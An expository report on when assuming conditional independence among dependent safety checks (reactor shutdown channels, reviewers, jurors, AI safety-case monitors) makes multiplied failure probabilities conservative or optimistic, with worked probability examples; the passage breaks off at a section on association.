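# Conditional independence assumptions about dependent safety checks, and when they are conservative

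## Safety checks, their assumptions, and what "conservative" means

A nuclear reactor may have two separate shutdown systems, as the UK's Sizewell B does, with either one able to stop the reactor when conditions become dangerous. To judge the plant's safety, an assessor has to estimate how likely both systems are to fail on the same occasion. The quickest method is to multiply the two systems' failure probabilities. This gives the right answer if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one system does not change the probability that the other fails. Under a conditional independence assumption, the failures can be related, but they become independent once the assessor knows some further quantity, such as how difficult the situation was. These assumptions matter wherever safety depends on several safeguards at once.

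In this report, a check is any test, barrier, reviewer or argument meant to prevent or detect a harmful failure. An assumption is a condition that must hold for a check or a safety argument to work. For example, a shutdown system can respond to overheating only if its temperature sensor reads correctly. A violation is the event that a check fails or that an assumption is false.

### Two systems and a million demands

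Reliability engineers call an occasion on which a protection system has to act a demand. The system's probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that it fails on a randomly selected one. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a pair of systems (they call them channels), each with a pfd of 10⁻³, or one in a thousand. They warn that nobody can, on the strength of those two figures, claim a pfd of 10⁻⁶ for the pair. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a million demands on such a pair turn out like this:

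| | B fails | B works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| A works | 900 | 998,100 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The totals in the margins of the table give the marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities of each event taken alone. Channels A and B each fail on 1,000 demands in a million, so each has a marginal probability of failure of 0.001. The four inner cells give the joint distribution, which is the probability of each combination of failing and working. Both channels fail together on 100 of the million demands, so the joint probability of failure is 0.0001.

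A conditional probability takes only the cases in which some other event has happened. Among the 1,000 demands on which A fails, B fails on 100, so the probability that B fails given that A fails is 0.1. That is a hundred times B's marginal probability. The chain rule ties the three kinds of probability together. With A and B now standing for the two failures:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which matches the table. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any two events, however closely related. If the events are independent, P(B given A) = P(B), and the chain rule reduces to the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). For this table, the product rule would give one joint failure in a million demands, but there are a hundred. With three checks, the chain rule has a third factor, the probability that C fails given that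 A and B have both failed, and each further check adds another factor.

Covariance measures how far a pair of events departs from independence. For events that either happen or do not, it is simply the gap between the true joint probability and the product:

Cov(A, B) = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

The covariance is zero exactly when the events are independent. It is positive when one violation makes the other more likely (positive dependence) and negative when one makes the other less likely. In the table it is 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099, which is 99 times the product of the individual probabilities. When failures are rare, a covariance that would be negligible in everyday statistics can make up nearly all of the risk.

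None of this could be inferred from the marginal totals alone, which would be the same whether the two channels never failed together or failed on exactly the same thousand demands.

### All must hold, or one is enough

What the joint probability does to the overall risk depends on how the checks fit together. Belt and braces, an example that Littlewood and Rushby borrow from the old saying, have a one-is-enough structure: the trousers stay up so long as either device holds. Engineers call such a system parallel or redundant. A string of old-fashioned fairy lights has an all-must-hold structure, because one dead bulb breaks the circuit and darkens the whole string. Engineers call that a series system. For two possible violations A and B, the probabilities of an unsafe outcome are:

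- one is enough: P(A and B)
- all must hold: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The first expression equals the joint probability and the second subtracts it, so an error in the joint probability changes the two results in opposite directions.

The same hardware can have both structures, depending on which failure is in question. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish failures of omission, in which a protection system does not act when it should, from failures of commission, in which it acts when it should not. If either of two channels can shut down a reactor, the pair is a one-is-enough system for omission but an all-must-hold system for commission, because avoiding a needless shutdown requires that neither channel trigger one. Depending on the setting, a needless activation may be a serious hazard, an expensive nuisance or only a false alarm.

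Safety arguments of any size tend to combine redundant checks that each depend on several assumptions. For example, a plant may have two shutdown channels, each of which works only if its sensors read correctly, its logic is right and its control rods move. Suppose each of these three assumptions is false with probability 0.001. If they are independent, each channel fails with probability 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.003. If the channels are also independent of each other, both fail with probability of about 0.000009. Evidence that the assumptions within a channel are independent does not show that the two channels are independent of each other, and the calculation needs both.

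The same nesting appears in safety cases, which industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context of use. Its core is a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets its safety objectives, so one false claim can undo the conclusion. In the paper's sketch for an advanced AI model, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause catastrophic harm by showing that it stays below each of several capability limits, which is an all-must-hold structure. The sketch also includes an AI assistant that monitors for misuse and refers suspicious activity to a member of staff. This monitoring might still prevent harm if the claim about the model's abilities were false, which would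 make it a second line of defence in a one-is-enough structure. The monitoring is itself all-must-hold, because the assistant has to flag the activity and the member of staff has to act on it.

### Conservative about what?

An estimate of risk is conservative if the true risk is no higher than the estimate, and optimistic if the true risk is higher. Both words describe an estimate of one particular risk, not a method or the temperament of the person using it.

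Working definitions in the nuclear industry compare an estimate with the best available estimate rather than with the true value, which is unknown. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by UK nuclear operators, gives the example of a worker's radiation dose in an accident, where the best estimate is 15 millisieverts and the conservative one is 60. The guide adds that "best estimate" is ambiguous because it could refer to the mean, the median or the most frequent value, and in a lopsided distribution the most frequent value can be well below the mean.

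*Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013), compiled for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguishes conservative analysis from bounding analysis. The result of a conservative analysis is meant to be worse than the expected outcome, while the result of a bounding analysis is at least as bad as any credible outcome. An analyst who is unsure how often an operator will make a certain mistake could, for a conservative analysis, choose a probability that the real one is unlikely to exceed. For a bounding analysis, the analyst would set the probability to 1. Only setting it to 1 is safe whatever the real probability is, because even a figure four times the best estimate is optimistic if the best estimate is ten times too low.

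Multiplying conservative estimates for two channels can still give an optimistic estimate for the pair. If an assessor doubles both marginal probabilities in the table, from 0.001 to 0.002, each figure is conservative for its own channel. But their product is 0.000004, and the true joint probability is 0.0001, so the estimate for the pair is optimistic by a factor of 25. The assessor would have to overstate each channel's failure probability tenfold for the product to reach the true value.

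The opposite problem, excessive conservatism, is also common, and the Safety Case Forum considers it the more frequent of the two in current safety cases. If a dose calculation multiplies three quantities, and the analyst sets each at ten times its best estimate, the resulting dose is a thousand times the best estimate. Both calculations multiply their inputs, but the dose is the product of its three factors, whereas the joint probability of two failures is the product of their marginal probabilities only if the failures are independent.

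A number can also be conservative for one risk and optimistic for another, so calling it conservative means little without naming the risk it is supposed to bound. The guide describes a tank of radioactive liquor that gave off its own heat. The designers sized the cooling for the highest heat load and fitted four cooling coils. That heat load was conservative for judging whether the coils could remove enough heat, but optimistic for judging whether they might remove too much, and the operators found that the tank was over-cooled. They took two coils out of use, and a later safety review found that radioactive liquor could have leaked into an idle coil and flowed out past the shielding when someone brought the coil back into service. The guide also warns that exaggerating an accident risk can lead to extra maintenance inspections, which give workers real radiation doses year after year.

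### A coin of unknown bias

So far the probabilities have been facts about the plant. An assessor usually does not know them, and this ignorance can itself create dependence. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world. They illustrate the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows that the coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, and no amount of study removes this aleatory uncertainty. If they do not know whether the coin is fair, they also have epistemic uncertainty about its bias (the chance that it lands heads), which they can reduce by tossing the coin many times and counting the heads.

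An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture frames this as a question about independence. Someone picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.1, and we can assume the other does so with probability 0.9. To someone who knows which coin was picked, the tosses are independent, so a head on the first toss does not change the probability of a head on the second.

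Now consider a person who has not seen which coin it is. The chance of a head on the first toss is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5, and the same goes for the second toss. If the tosses were independent for this person, two heads in a row would have probability 0.25. The true figure comes from averaging over the coins:

P(two heads) = 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41

By the chain rule, the probability of a second head given a first is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. The first toss does not physically influence the second, but it is evidence about which coin was chosen. After one head, the probability that the coin is the one that favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The covariance between the tosses is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which equals the variance of the bias. If both coins had the same bias, the variance would be zero and the tosses would be independent.

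The tosses are thus conditionally independent given the bias, but dependent for anyone who does not know it. In the case of two safety channels, a failure corresponds to heads, and the unknown bias could be, for example, the unknown competence of the team that built both channels. An assessor who sees one channel fail in testing has reason to think worse of the other, even if nothing physical connects them.

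*Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes two kinds of dependence in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a system failure back to combinations of smaller failures. "Objective" dependence is between the failures themselves, as when the same storm floods two pumps. "State-of-knowledge" dependence is between the estimates of their probabilities. An analysis can contain both, and removing one does not remove the other.

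The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of choice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise, so the label can change when better instruments arrive. The same quantity can also involve both kinds. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* uses the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers learn its statistics from a limited historical record, so their description of the randomness is also uncertain.

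NRC guidance divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's parameters, about the model itself and about its completeness. For the coin, the bias is a parameter. Independence of the tosses, once the bias is fixed, is an assumption of the model itself, and an observer could be wrong about it too, for instance if the person tossing has learned to repeat a throw.

### What an assessor can measure

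Testing can often estimate marginal probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby judge that random testing can give strong evidence for a single channel's pfd down to about 10⁻⁴, provided that the test demands occur with the same frequencies as in real operation and that the testers can reliably tell a right response from a wrong one. A channel with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has about a 5% chance of handling 30,000 demands without a failure, so a test of that length with no failures is fair evidence that a channel's pfd is below 10⁻⁴. At one demand a minute, the test takes about three weeks.

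Under the product rule, two channels of that quality would have a joint pfd of 10⁻⁸. To check that figure directly at the same level of confidence, the testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure, which would take some 570 years at one demand a minute. They also cannot calculate the joint pfd from the two channels' pfds alone, because it equals their product plus a covariance. Littlewood and Rushby point out that an assessor who knows both channels' pfds still does not know this covariance. To support a claim of 10⁻⁸, the assessor would have to know the covariance to within about 10⁻⁸.

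The joint distribution becomes harder to estimate as checks are added. Ten checks have ten marginal probabilities but 1,024 combinations of failing and working, and nobody has ever seen most of the combinations that matter for safety. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling*, by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, reviews methods for assessing risk when information about dependence is incomplete, as it nearly always is for rare failures. The assessor has decent figures for the separate checks but almost no data on how they fail together, and still has to estimate the overall risk.

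## What it means for assumptions to be independent given a composite quantity

When data on joint failures are scarce, an assessor can look for another quantity that accounts for the dependence. Suppose several checks fail together only because they all do badly in storms. The assessor then needs to know how often storms occur, and how often each check fails in storms and in calm weather. Testing can supply those figures one check at a time, without waiting for several checks to fail at once. The method works only if storms account for all of the dependence, a condition that conditional independence makes precise.

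### The definition

Let V₁, …, Vₙ be violations, and let Z be a composite quantity, which is a single variable that summarises several influences or results. The violations are conditionally independent given Z if, at every value z that Z can take,

P(V₁ and … and Vₙ given z) = P(V₁ given z) × … × P(Vₙ given z)

and the same is true of every smaller group of the violations. For two violations, an equivalent condition is that P(V₁ given V₂ and z) = P(V₁ given z). To someone who already knows z, the failure of the second check is no evidence about the first.

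The standard reference is *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (Dawid, 1979), which showed that a few simple properties of conditional independence provide a framework for much of statistical inference. *Conditional Independence*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, credits Dawid with the first systematic study of the subject.

The product has to hold at every value of Z because one value may account for most of the risk. Suppose two checks never fail in calm weather. In storms, which make up 1% of occasions, they fail a tenth of the time, and always together. Both checks then fail on one occasion in a thousand. An assessor who assumed independence given the weather would calculate one in ten thousand, even though the assumption is correct on 99% of occasions.

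The product rule has to hold for every group of violations because a test of each pair can miss a dependence among three. Suppose that three checks each fail on 10,000 of a million occasions. All three fail together on 100 occasions, and each check's other 9,900 failures happen while the other two work. Any two checks then fail together on 100 occasions, as independence predicts (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), so the failures are pairwise independent. If they were mutually independent, meaning that the product rule also held for all three, we would expect all three checks to fail together on one occasion rather than 100.

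Conditional independence does not imply ordinary, unconditional independence, as in the case of the coin of unknown bias. The converse fails too, and the Oxford notes illustrate this with records of 674 defendants in Florida murder cases between 1976 and 1987. Courts sentenced 11% of the white defendants and 8% of the black defendants to death, so the sentence looks roughly independent of the defendant's race. But where the victim was white, the figures were 11% for white defendants and 23% for black defendants. Where the victim was black, the courts sentenced none of 16 white defendants to death and 4 of 143 black defendants. Black defendants had the higher rate in both groups. Three-quarters of them, however, were in cases with a black victim, where death sentences were rare, and this hid the difference in the totals. (The notes say that the difference within the groups is not statistically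 significant in a sample of this size, but the same proportions in a much larger sample would be.)

An assessor therefore cannot infer independence given Z from a lack of correlation in the overall data, or rule it out from a strong correlation.

### Averaging over the conditions

Write pᵢ(z) for the probability that check i fails when Z has the value z. If the failures are conditionally independent given Z, the probability that all the checks fail at a given z is the product of the pᵢ(z). The overall probability is the average of these products, weighted by how often each z occurs:

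P(all fail) = E[p₁(Z) × … × pₙ(Z)]

The E stands for expectation, which is this weighted average. The product rule carries out the same two steps in the opposite order. It first averages each check's failure probability over all conditions and then multiplies the averages. For two checks, the difference between the two results is a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[p₁(Z)] × E[p₂(Z)] + Cov(p₁(Z), p₂(Z))

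This covariance measures whether the two failure probabilities rise and fall together as conditions change. It is positive if conditions that are bad for one check tend to be bad for the other, and negative if they tend to be good for the other. If either check performs equally well in all conditions, the covariance is zero and the product rule is exact.

For a worked example, suppose that conditions are good with probability 0.95 and bad with probability 0.05. There are three checks, and each fails with probability 0.02 in good conditions and 0.6 in bad ones. Given the conditions, the failures are independent. Then:

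- marginal probability that a check fails: 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.049
- all three fail, by the product rule: 0.049³ ≈ 0.00012
- all three fail, by the averaging formula: 0.95 × 0.02³ + 0.05 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.0108

The true joint probability is about 92 times the product. Bad conditions make up 5% of occasions but account for more than 99.9% of the triple failures.

The chain rule shows where the factor of 92 comes from. The first check fails with probability 0.049. Its failure raises the probability that conditions are bad from 0.05 to 0.61, so the second check fails with probability 0.375. After two failures, the probability that conditions are bad is 0.98, so the third check fails with probability 0.588. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce the joint failure probability only to about 0.0065, whereas the product rule would give a twentyfold reduction.

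Measuring the dependence between pairs of checks would not have been enough to find the true figure. Of the joint probability of 0.0108, the product of the marginals contributes 0.0001, the covariances between pairs contribute 0.0023, and a third-order term contributes 0.0083. The third-order term is large because the failure probability is usually low but occasionally very high. An assessor who measured every pair correctly and assumed no further dependence among the three checks would arrive at about 0.0025, less than a quarter of the true figure.

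### Summaries of causes and scores of results

In the three-check example, Z describes the circumstances in which the checks have to work. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic account of this kind of quantity in 1956. If two events A and B occur together more often than chance would predict and neither causes the other, he argued, they have a common cause C. In his account, C makes both events more likely, and A and B are independent given C and also given its absence. He said that C "screens off" A from B. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* notes, these conditions together entail the positive correlation that the cause is meant to explain. A short calculation with the averaging formula confirms it:

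Cov(A, B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A given C) − P(A given not C)] × [P(B given C) − P(B given not C)]

Both differences in brackets are positive, so the covariance is also positive. For two of the three checks above, where C means bad conditions, it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.016.

Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, give the example of fever and headaches. When the two tend to occur together, people look for a disease that causes both rather than suppose that one causes the other. Screening off can fail if one event does affect the other. For example, a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval before reading a document may read it less carefully, which would make the two reviewers' mistakes related even among documents of exactly the same difficulty.

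Other composites, such as a total audit score, the number of alarms that sounded, or the number of barriers that failed, summarise results. Conditioning on such a quantity usually creates dependence that was not there before.

Suppose channel A fails if and only if U = 1, and channel B fails if and only if V = 1. U could stand for a fault in A's power supply and V for a fault in B's. Each equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and they are independent. The channels therefore fail independently, and both fail with probability 0.01. Now take the total number of faults, U + V, as the composite:

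| U + V | Probability | P(A fails) | P(B fails) | Product | P(both fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the total is 0 or 2, both outcomes are certain, so multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the correct result. If the total is 1, exactly one channel fails. Each fails with probability 0.5, but they never fail together, so the failures are perfectly negatively correlated. An assessor who assumed independence given U + V and used the averaging formula would get 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.055, which is 5.5 times the true figure of 0.01 obtained by multiplying the marginals.

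U and V are both causes of failure, so building a composite from causes is not enough to make the checks independent given that composite. In the three-check example, the bad conditions act on every check, whereas here a power supply fault in A or B affects only that check. The total is an effect of both faults, so an assessor who knows the total can learn about one fault from the other. A common effect leaves two checks independent until someone conditions on it. The philosopher David Papineau calls two quantities causally linked if one causes the other or if they have a common cause, but not if they have only a common effect.

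Investigators can condition on an effect without intending to. For example, a plant might keep one set of files for near misses, in which one of two barriers failed and the other held, and another for accidents, in which both failed. Someone who read only the near-miss files could conclude that one barrier always holds when the other fails, even if the barriers usually fail together.

Even the fact under investigation can be a common effect. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) describes two intelligence agents who each watch a different suspect and cannot communicate. The suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon, and each agent uses their own suspect's movements to predict whether the meeting will happen. If nothing influences both suspects, the two predictions are independent. But they are dependent given that there was no meeting. Suppose we know this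 and learn that the first agent predicted a meeting. Then the first suspect must have left home, so the second must have stayed in, and the second agent must have predicted no meeting.

### Coarse bands

Checks can remain dependent after the value of a composite is known, even if the composite summarises the right causes. A common reason for this residual dependence is that people record the composite too coarsely. For example, storm severity varies continuously, but a test report may say only "good conditions" or "bad conditions".

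Suppose the bad conditions in the three-check example are equally often moderate and extreme. Each check fails with probability 0.3 in moderate conditions and 0.9 in extreme ones. The average is still 0.6, so the test results for each check are the same as before. But the probability that all three fail in bad conditions is now the average of 0.3³ and 0.9³, or 0.378, rather than 0.6³, or 0.216. Over all conditions, the joint failure probability is 0.0189, which is 75% higher than an assessor would calculate from the two recorded bands.

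The reasoning from the original example also applies within one band. If one check fails in conditions recorded as bad, the conditions were probably extreme, so the other checks are more likely to fail too. When every check gets worse as severity increases, the dependence left within a band cannot be negative. Narrower bands reduce this dependence. If no check's failure probability varies by more than d within a band, the covariance between two checks in that band is at most d²/4, so halving d cuts this limit to a quarter.

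### Whether the claim says anything

Someone who defends a conditional independence assumption can answer each objection of this kind by proposing a finer quantity. If the failures are still related given the weather, they may be independent given the weather and the age of the equipment, or given those and some third factor nobody has thought of. This search will always succeed eventually, because a fine enough quantity determines whether each check fails, and the failures are then trivially independent given that quantity. Finding such a quantity is therefore worthless as a defense of the assumption.

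Suppes and Zanotti prove that a finite set of two-valued variables, such as whether each of several checks fails, has a joint distribution if and only if some further variable makes them conditionally independent. To construct this variable, they give each combination of outcomes its own label and use the label as the variable's value. Three checks have eight combinations, one of which is "A and B fail, C works". Given that label, A and B each fail with probability 1 and C fails with probability 0. Given any label, every outcome has probability 0 or 1, so the product of the individual probabilities always equals the joint probability.

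Checks that all operate on the same occasion always meet the theorem's condition, because they have a joint distribution even if nobody knows what it is. The condition can fail in quantum mechanics, where some sets of measurements have no joint distribution and so no hidden variable of this kind. But the variable doesn't help an assessor, because its value includes the outcome of every check. An assessor who knew how often each value occurs would already know the joint distribution, and the averaging formula would only return the numbers put into it. Suppes and Zanotti say that the variable's "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest.

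A theorem in *Causality and Symmetry* implies that if exactly one of two checks fails on every occasion, any quantity that makes them conditionally independent must determine which one fails. At each value of the quantity, the checks have some probabilities of failure p₁ and p₂. The probability that both fail is p₁ × p₂, which must be 0, so one of the checks is certain to work. The probability that both work is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), which must also be 0, so the other is certain to fail.

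The statement "these checks are independent given some underlying factor" is true of any set of checks, so it is no evidence about the risk. It is informative only if the assessor names the factor in advance and can find its value without looking at which checks failed. An engineer can then test the claim by grouping past occasions by that factor and comparing, within each group, the rate of joint failure with the product of the separate failure rates.

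Restricting the hidden factor to a few values may still leave the conditional independence assumption untestable. Suppose an assessor does not observe the conditions in the three-check example, and assumes only that there are two kinds and that the checks are independent given the kind. This model has seven unknowns: the probability of bad conditions and two failure probabilities for each check. The joint distribution of three checks has eight probabilities that add up to 1, so the data provide only seven independent numbers. That leaves none to test the model with, and even a perfect fit would be little evidence that the assumption is right. With four checks, the data provide fifteen independent numbers for nine unknowns, so a test becomes possible, but it requires enough joint failures to estimate all fifteen.

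### Interchangeable checks

A composite with a clear meaning guarantees conditional independence in one important case, when violations are interchangeable (or exchangeable) for an assessor. This means that swapping the checks does not change any of the assessor's joint probabilities. For example, the probability that the first and second checks fail while the third works is the same as the probability that the second and third fail while the first works.

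Suppose an unlimited pool of reviewers all read the same design, which contains a flaw, and the assessor knows nothing that would distinguish one reviewer from another. Bruno de Finetti published a theorem in 1937 showing that for any infinite sequence of interchangeable events, there is a quantity θ between 0 and 1 such that, given θ, the events are independent and each has probability θ. Here, θ is the proportion of the pool who would miss the flaw, which is high for a subtle flaw and low for an obvious one. Unlike the labels that Suppes and Zanotti construct, θ does not determine which reviewers fail, and the assessor could estimate it for a given design by asking many reviewers to read the design.

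The probability that n reviewers from the pool all miss the flaw is then E[θⁿ]. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) is at least as large as the function of the average. Since θⁿ is convex for values of θ between 0 and 1,

E[θⁿ] ≥ (E[θ])ⁿ

The right-hand side is the product rule, so for interchangeable checks that belong to an unlimited sequence of this kind, the product rule never overstates the probability that all of them fail. With two or more checks, it is exact only if θ is the same on every occasion, and otherwise it is optimistic. The three checks in the worked example are interchangeable, with θ equal to 0.02 in good conditions and 0.6 in bad ones. The inequality also applies to 1 − θ, so the probability that all three checks work is higher than the product too (0.897, compared with 0.860).

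The theorem applies only if the sequence is unlimited. Suppose exactly one of two checks fails every time, and each fails half the time. The checks are interchangeable, but they never fail together, while the product rule would give a 0.25 probability that both fail. A third check could not be added so that every pair behaves this way, because at least two of any three checks must have the same outcome. If a set of N checks is interchangeable, the correlation between any two of them cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1). This allows perfect negative correlation for a pair, but the limit for a pool of 100 reviewers is about −0.01.

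Whether two checks are interchangeable depends on what the assessor knows. Two anonymous reviewers stop being interchangeable when the assessor learns that one of them helped to write the design. For checks that differ in kind, such as a pressure sensor and a human inspector, which are never interchangeable, Jensen's inequality does not determine the direction of the error, and the assessor has to ask whether the same conditions are bad for both.

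### Juries and the whole problem

Researchers who study juries have looked closely at what to condition on. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and the votes are right or wrong independently, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1. In this report's terms, each juror is a check and a wrong vote is a violation.

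Dietrich and Spiekermann note that jurors' opinions are seldom unconditionally independent, because competent jurors all respond to the truth. If one juror votes "guilty", the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the next juror is more likely to vote "guilty" too. The usual formulation of the theorem therefore assumes that opinions are independent given the truth.

Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the truth is rarely the only influence jurors share. In one of their examples, jurors see more good in the defendant when the sun is shining. Even if we know that the defendant is innocent, an "innocent" vote from one juror makes it more likely that the weather is sunny, and so that the next juror votes the same way. Shared evidence has the same effect and is harder to avoid. In another of their examples, a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that gives a false negative, so any number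 of them may agree on the wrong answer.

Keeping the jurors apart would not prevent this. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) cautions that this does not make the votes independent. Voters also share a language, concepts and methods, and may share distractions such as heat or noise in the room.

Dietrich and Spiekermann propose conditioning on the problem, which they define as the truth together with all the common causes of the opinions. They prove that if no opinion causes another, the opinions are independent given their common causes. The opinions are also independent given the whole problem, provided that the truth is not a joint effect of the opinions or of influences that each act on a single juror, as it was for the two intelligence agents. The proof assumes that each variable depends probabilistically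 only on its direct causes and its effects. Conditioning on the problem justifies independence much better than conditioning on the truth alone, because it also accounts for the evidence and the weather.

If jurors are independent only given the problem, their competence must be judged problem by problem. A juror who is right 74% of the time may be wrong most of the time on problems with misleading evidence. Suppose that each juror is right with probability 0.8 on the 90% of problems that are easy and 0.2 on the 10% that are hard, which averages to 0.74. Condorcet's theorem, applied to this average, would imply that a large enough jury is almost never wrong. But under conditional independence, a large jury is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the hard ones, so it is right about 90% of the time, however many jurors are added. With three jurors the two calculations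 give similar results (0.83 and 0.82), but the difference grows with the size of the jury.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, prove a jury theorem in which large groups are fallible but still more reliable than small ones. They relate it to earlier work that applied de Finetti's theorem to interchangeable voters. Whether reliability increases with group size depends on voters being competent more often than not across the range of problems they face. If the proportions of easy and hard problems in the example above were reversed, adding jurors would make the majority less reliable.

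The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between independence and competence. Independence is plausible only if we condition on nearly everything the voters share. But the assumption that voters are competent whatever the facts are is plausible only if we condition on very little, because a detailed enough description will pick out some cases in which the evidence misleads everyone.

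Assessors of safety checks face the same choice when they decide how much to include in Z. If Z includes all the shared influences, the failures are more likely to be independent given Z, but the averaging formula then needs each check's failure probability at every value of Z. The overall failure rate, which is what testing most readily provides, is no longer enough to determine the probability that all the checks fail together. In the three-check example, each check would have the same marginal failure probability of 0.049 if it failed with probability 0.049 in all conditions, or if it never failed in good conditions and failed with probability 0.98 in bad ones. All three checks fail together with probability 0.00012 in the first case and 0.047 in the second.

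Adding detail to Z also leaves less data for each of its values. If Z records ten yes-or-no circumstances, it has 1,024 possible values, as many as ten pass-or-fail checks have combinations of outcomes, and the assessor introduced Z to avoid counting those combinations.

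## When multiplying overstates the risk and when it understates it

An assessor who cannot measure the dependence between checks may still know its direction. For example, two checks that both get worse in storms will probably fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Knowing the direction of the dependence and the structure of the system is often enough to tell whether the product rule is conservative or optimistic.

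### Two checks

Let A and B be the failures of two checks. Both checks hold unless A or B happens, so

P(both hold) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A and B)

The product rule would instead give

(1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A) × P(B)

The actual probability that both checks fail differs from the product by P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B), which is the covariance of the failures. The successes have the same covariance. If it is positive, the checks fail together and succeed together more often than the product rule predicts.

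If either check is enough for safety, the risk is the probability that both fail. Positive dependence makes this probability larger than the product of the two failure probabilities, so multiplying understates the risk. If both checks must hold, the risk is the probability that at least one fails. Multiplying the probabilities that each holds then overstates the risk, because positive dependence makes them more likely to hold together. Negative dependence reverses both results.

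*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves both results for AI agents that work in sequence or as backups for each other. The two cases are easy to confuse, and the paper states both under the heading "The bound is not conservative", even though the product is conservative under positive dependence for a chain in which every agent must succeed. Multiplying understates the risk when agents are redundant, as when a reviewer is supposed to catch a writer's mistakes.

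The covariance shifts both probabilities by the same amount, but its relative effect on the risk can be very different. For the two channels that each fail on 1,000 demands in a million, the product rule gives a risk a hundred times too low if one working channel is enough. If both had to work, the true risk would be 0.0019 and the product rule would give 0.001999, which is 5% too high. Even if the channels always failed together, the product rule would overstate the risk by no more than a factor of two when both must work, but it would understate the risk by a factor of a thousand when one is enough.

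The three checks that fail with probability 0.02 in good conditions and 0.6 in bad ones follow the same pattern. All three hold with probability 0.897, while multiplying their individual probabilities of holding gives 0.860. If safety requires all three to hold, the true risk is 0.103 and the product rule gives 0.140, an overstatement of about 36%. If one check is enough, the product rule understates the risk by a factor of 92.

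### Why pairs do not settle the direction

With three or more checks, positive dependence between every pair does not guarantee either result. Suppose three checks all fail with probability 0.28, and each of the three ways for exactly two to hold has probability 0.24. Each check then holds with probability 0.48. Each pair holds together with probability 0.24, which is more than 0.48² ≈ 0.230, so every pair is positively correlated. But the three checks never all hold, while the product rule gives that outcome a probability of 0.48³ ≈ 0.11. An assessor who expected the product rule to be conservative for a system that needs all three checks to hold would give this system an 11% chance of being safe, when the true chance is zero.

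The correlations in this example are weak, at about 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Stronger ones would rule it out. Suppose each check holds with probability p and each pair holds together with probability q. The occasions on which A and B both hold, and those on which A and C both hold, all fall within the occasions on which A holds. They must therefore overlap enough that

P(all three hold) ≥ 2q − p

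If each pair has correlation ρ, then q = p² + ρp(1 − p). Substituting this and comparing the result with p³ shows that the product rule cannot overstate P(all three hold) if ρ is at least half the failure probability, (1 − p)/2. That threshold is 0.26 in the example. It is only 0.0005 for checks that fail once in a thousand occasions, so when three such checks must all hold, almost any measurable positive correlation between the pairs is enough.

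Pairwise correlations are much less informative about joint failure. The same argument, with failures and successes exchanged, requires a correlation of at least p/2, which is nearly 0.5 for reliable checks. Suppose three checks each fail on 1% of occasions, always in pairs, and each pair fails together on 0.5% of occasions. The correlation between any two is about 0.49, but all three never fail together. If the system needs only one check to work, it never fails, so the product rule's estimate of one in a million is conservative despite the strong positive correlations.

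Pairwise data can also show whether multiplying overstates or understates the risk without showing by how much. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two joint distributions in which each of three checks holds with probability 0.6 and each pair holds together with probability of about 0.465. All three hold with probability 0.392 in one distribution and 0.330 in the other. The product rule gives 0.216, so it is conservative in both cases for a system that needs all three checks to hold, but an assessor could not tell from any amount of pairwise data which distribution is the true one.

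### Association

To know the direction for any number of checks, an assessor needs two inequalities:

- P(all fail) ≥ the product of the failure probabilities
- P(all hold) ≥ the product of the probabilities of holding

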